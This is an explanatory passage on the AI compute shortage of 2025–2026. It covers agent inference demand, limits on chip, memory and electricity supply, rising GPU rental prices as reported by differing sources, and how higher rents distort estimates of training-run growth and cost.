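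Chip supply is tightest for agents, which reread long histories at every step. In late 2025 the world's Blackwell chips could have generated about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens. Epoch AI estimates potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so there may already be a shortage for long requests. Epoch AI found in November that software and hardware improvements had helped capacity for agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, but capacity still grew less than half as much as estimated demand.

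Developers have already had to choose between uses of their computing power. OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, in early 2026 to free capacity for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), and Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits on Claude Code in April. Developers' own staff add to the demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

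Serving users and reinforcement learning only partly compete with large training runs for chips. Pre-training needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips with fast links between them, while scattered data centres can handle users' requests. Separate sites can also generate the attempts used in reinforcement learning, since the chips doing this hardly need to communicate. A developer could therefore be short of computing power for its customers and still have a cluster suitable for a large run. But a cluster used for training could have been earning money from customers, so a run costs more in lost sales when the service is busier.

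### What limits the supply of computing power

Buying more chips means that several industries have to expand together. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on new capacity, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

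AI chips also need specialised memory that delivers data quickly. Memory makers have moved production toward it and toward memory for servers, which leaves less for everyone else. The New Indian Express's *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* cites the research firm TrendForce, which expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. Inference and reinforcement learning depend on memory more than pre-training does, so the shift toward them worsens the shortage.

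Electricity is also a constraint. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer that has the chips still needs a data centre with enough power to run them, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

The building time matters because the runs grow so quickly. Growth of five times a year multiplies compute by about 30 in 2.1 years, so a developer that wanted to stay on the trend would have to start building for a run 30 times as large as the one it was training. If demand then disappointed, its site would be far larger than it needed. If it planned more cautiously, for growth of 2.5 times a year, its site would suit a run only seven times as large, and if the trend continued, no amount of money would quickly make up the difference.

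The capacity of the largest data centre has grown more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which has grown fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If nothing larger opens first, the capacity of the largest data centre will grow about 2.5-fold in the 14 months from November 2026. Developers can get around the limit by running one training job across several sites or by training for longer. Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 a year, without which training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year.

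### Rents when money outruns chips

When buyers have more money and sellers can't add chips for a year or two, the price rises. Suppose 10 million chips rent for $2.00 an hour and customers' combined budgets grow 40%. The rent rises to $2.80, and customers get the same amount of computation as before. A small customer that raises its budget alone will get more chips with little effect on the price. But Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to move the price they pay. They used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and both want several times more each year.

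Chip rents rose in 2026, although sources disagree about how much. In October, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published the data firm Ornn Data's figures on rents for Nvidia's chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and the Russian *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) give differing accounts of those figures. In August, 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reported a separate series from another firm, Silicon Data.

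| Chip | Period in 2026 | Change in rent | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | January to October | +35% or +54% | Ornn Data, two accounts |
| H100 | January to early August | about +50% | Silicon Data |
| H200 | January to October | +143% or +160% | Ornn Data, two accounts |
| B200 | January to October | +111% or +120% | Ornn Data, two accounts |
| B200 | January to early August | about +10% to +20% | Silicon Data |
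| A100 | January to October | +9% | Ornn Data, one account |

The sources also disagree about the timing. In Ornn Data's series, rents for the H100 and B200 fell by about 23% in the first quarter and began to recover only in the spring. Yet Broadband Breakfast reported in April that prices had risen 48% "in recent months", and Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had already risen about 30% that year. Prices can also differ by measure on a single day. In mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

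All the series still agree that rents were higher in the summer or autumn than in January, even though the chips should have become cheaper with age. Sellers of computing power describe an even tighter market. 고's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* quotes a sales executive at Nebius, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, who expects all capacity coming into use in 2027 to sell out. The chief executive of Crusoe, a data-centre company, claims that an H100 now costs more to rent than when it first became available in 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-year rental in 2023 cost about $3 an hour, so the claim holds for October's advertised rates but not for the prices customers actually paid.

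If a developer doubles its budget while chip rents rise 35%, its training run gets only 1.48 times as much compute. The budget's share of that growth, measured in logs, is 176%, because higher rents cancel part of what the extra money would have bought. In a shortage, budgets for new capacity can therefore grow quickly without making runs much larger, and looking only at spending would lead to an overestimate of how fast runs are growing.

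The standard way of estimating costs would miss part of this. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, an H100 would have lost about 23% of its value between January and October 2026, but its rent rose by 35% to 54%. If rents are the better guide to value, estimates of amortised cost for runs on such chips would be too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The error grows over time, so it would also distort growth rates.

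Customers who fixed their rental rates two years ago now pay less than the market rate, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its capacity under long contracts. These customers pay higher rates when they renew, or when they need more capacity than they have booked, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

Purchase prices have gone up too. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for workstations, sold for about $8,565 when it came out in March 2025 and now lists at $16,000. Frontier runs don't use this card, but the memory shortage behind much of the increase also affects the chips they do use. Epoch AI measured a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar up to the end of 2025, and part of that gain could therefore reverse in the 2026 data.

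The shortage may already be easing. In late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared within a few weeks. Possible causes include the first large shipments of Rubin chips and the fall in AI shares, which made it harder for some chip-rental companies to borrow. A few weeks of falling rents aren't enough to identify the cause, and rents had already dropped and recovered once in 2026. If rents keep falling, developers will be able to buy computation more easily than they could in the summer, and the size of the largest runs will again depend mainly on how much they are willing to spend.
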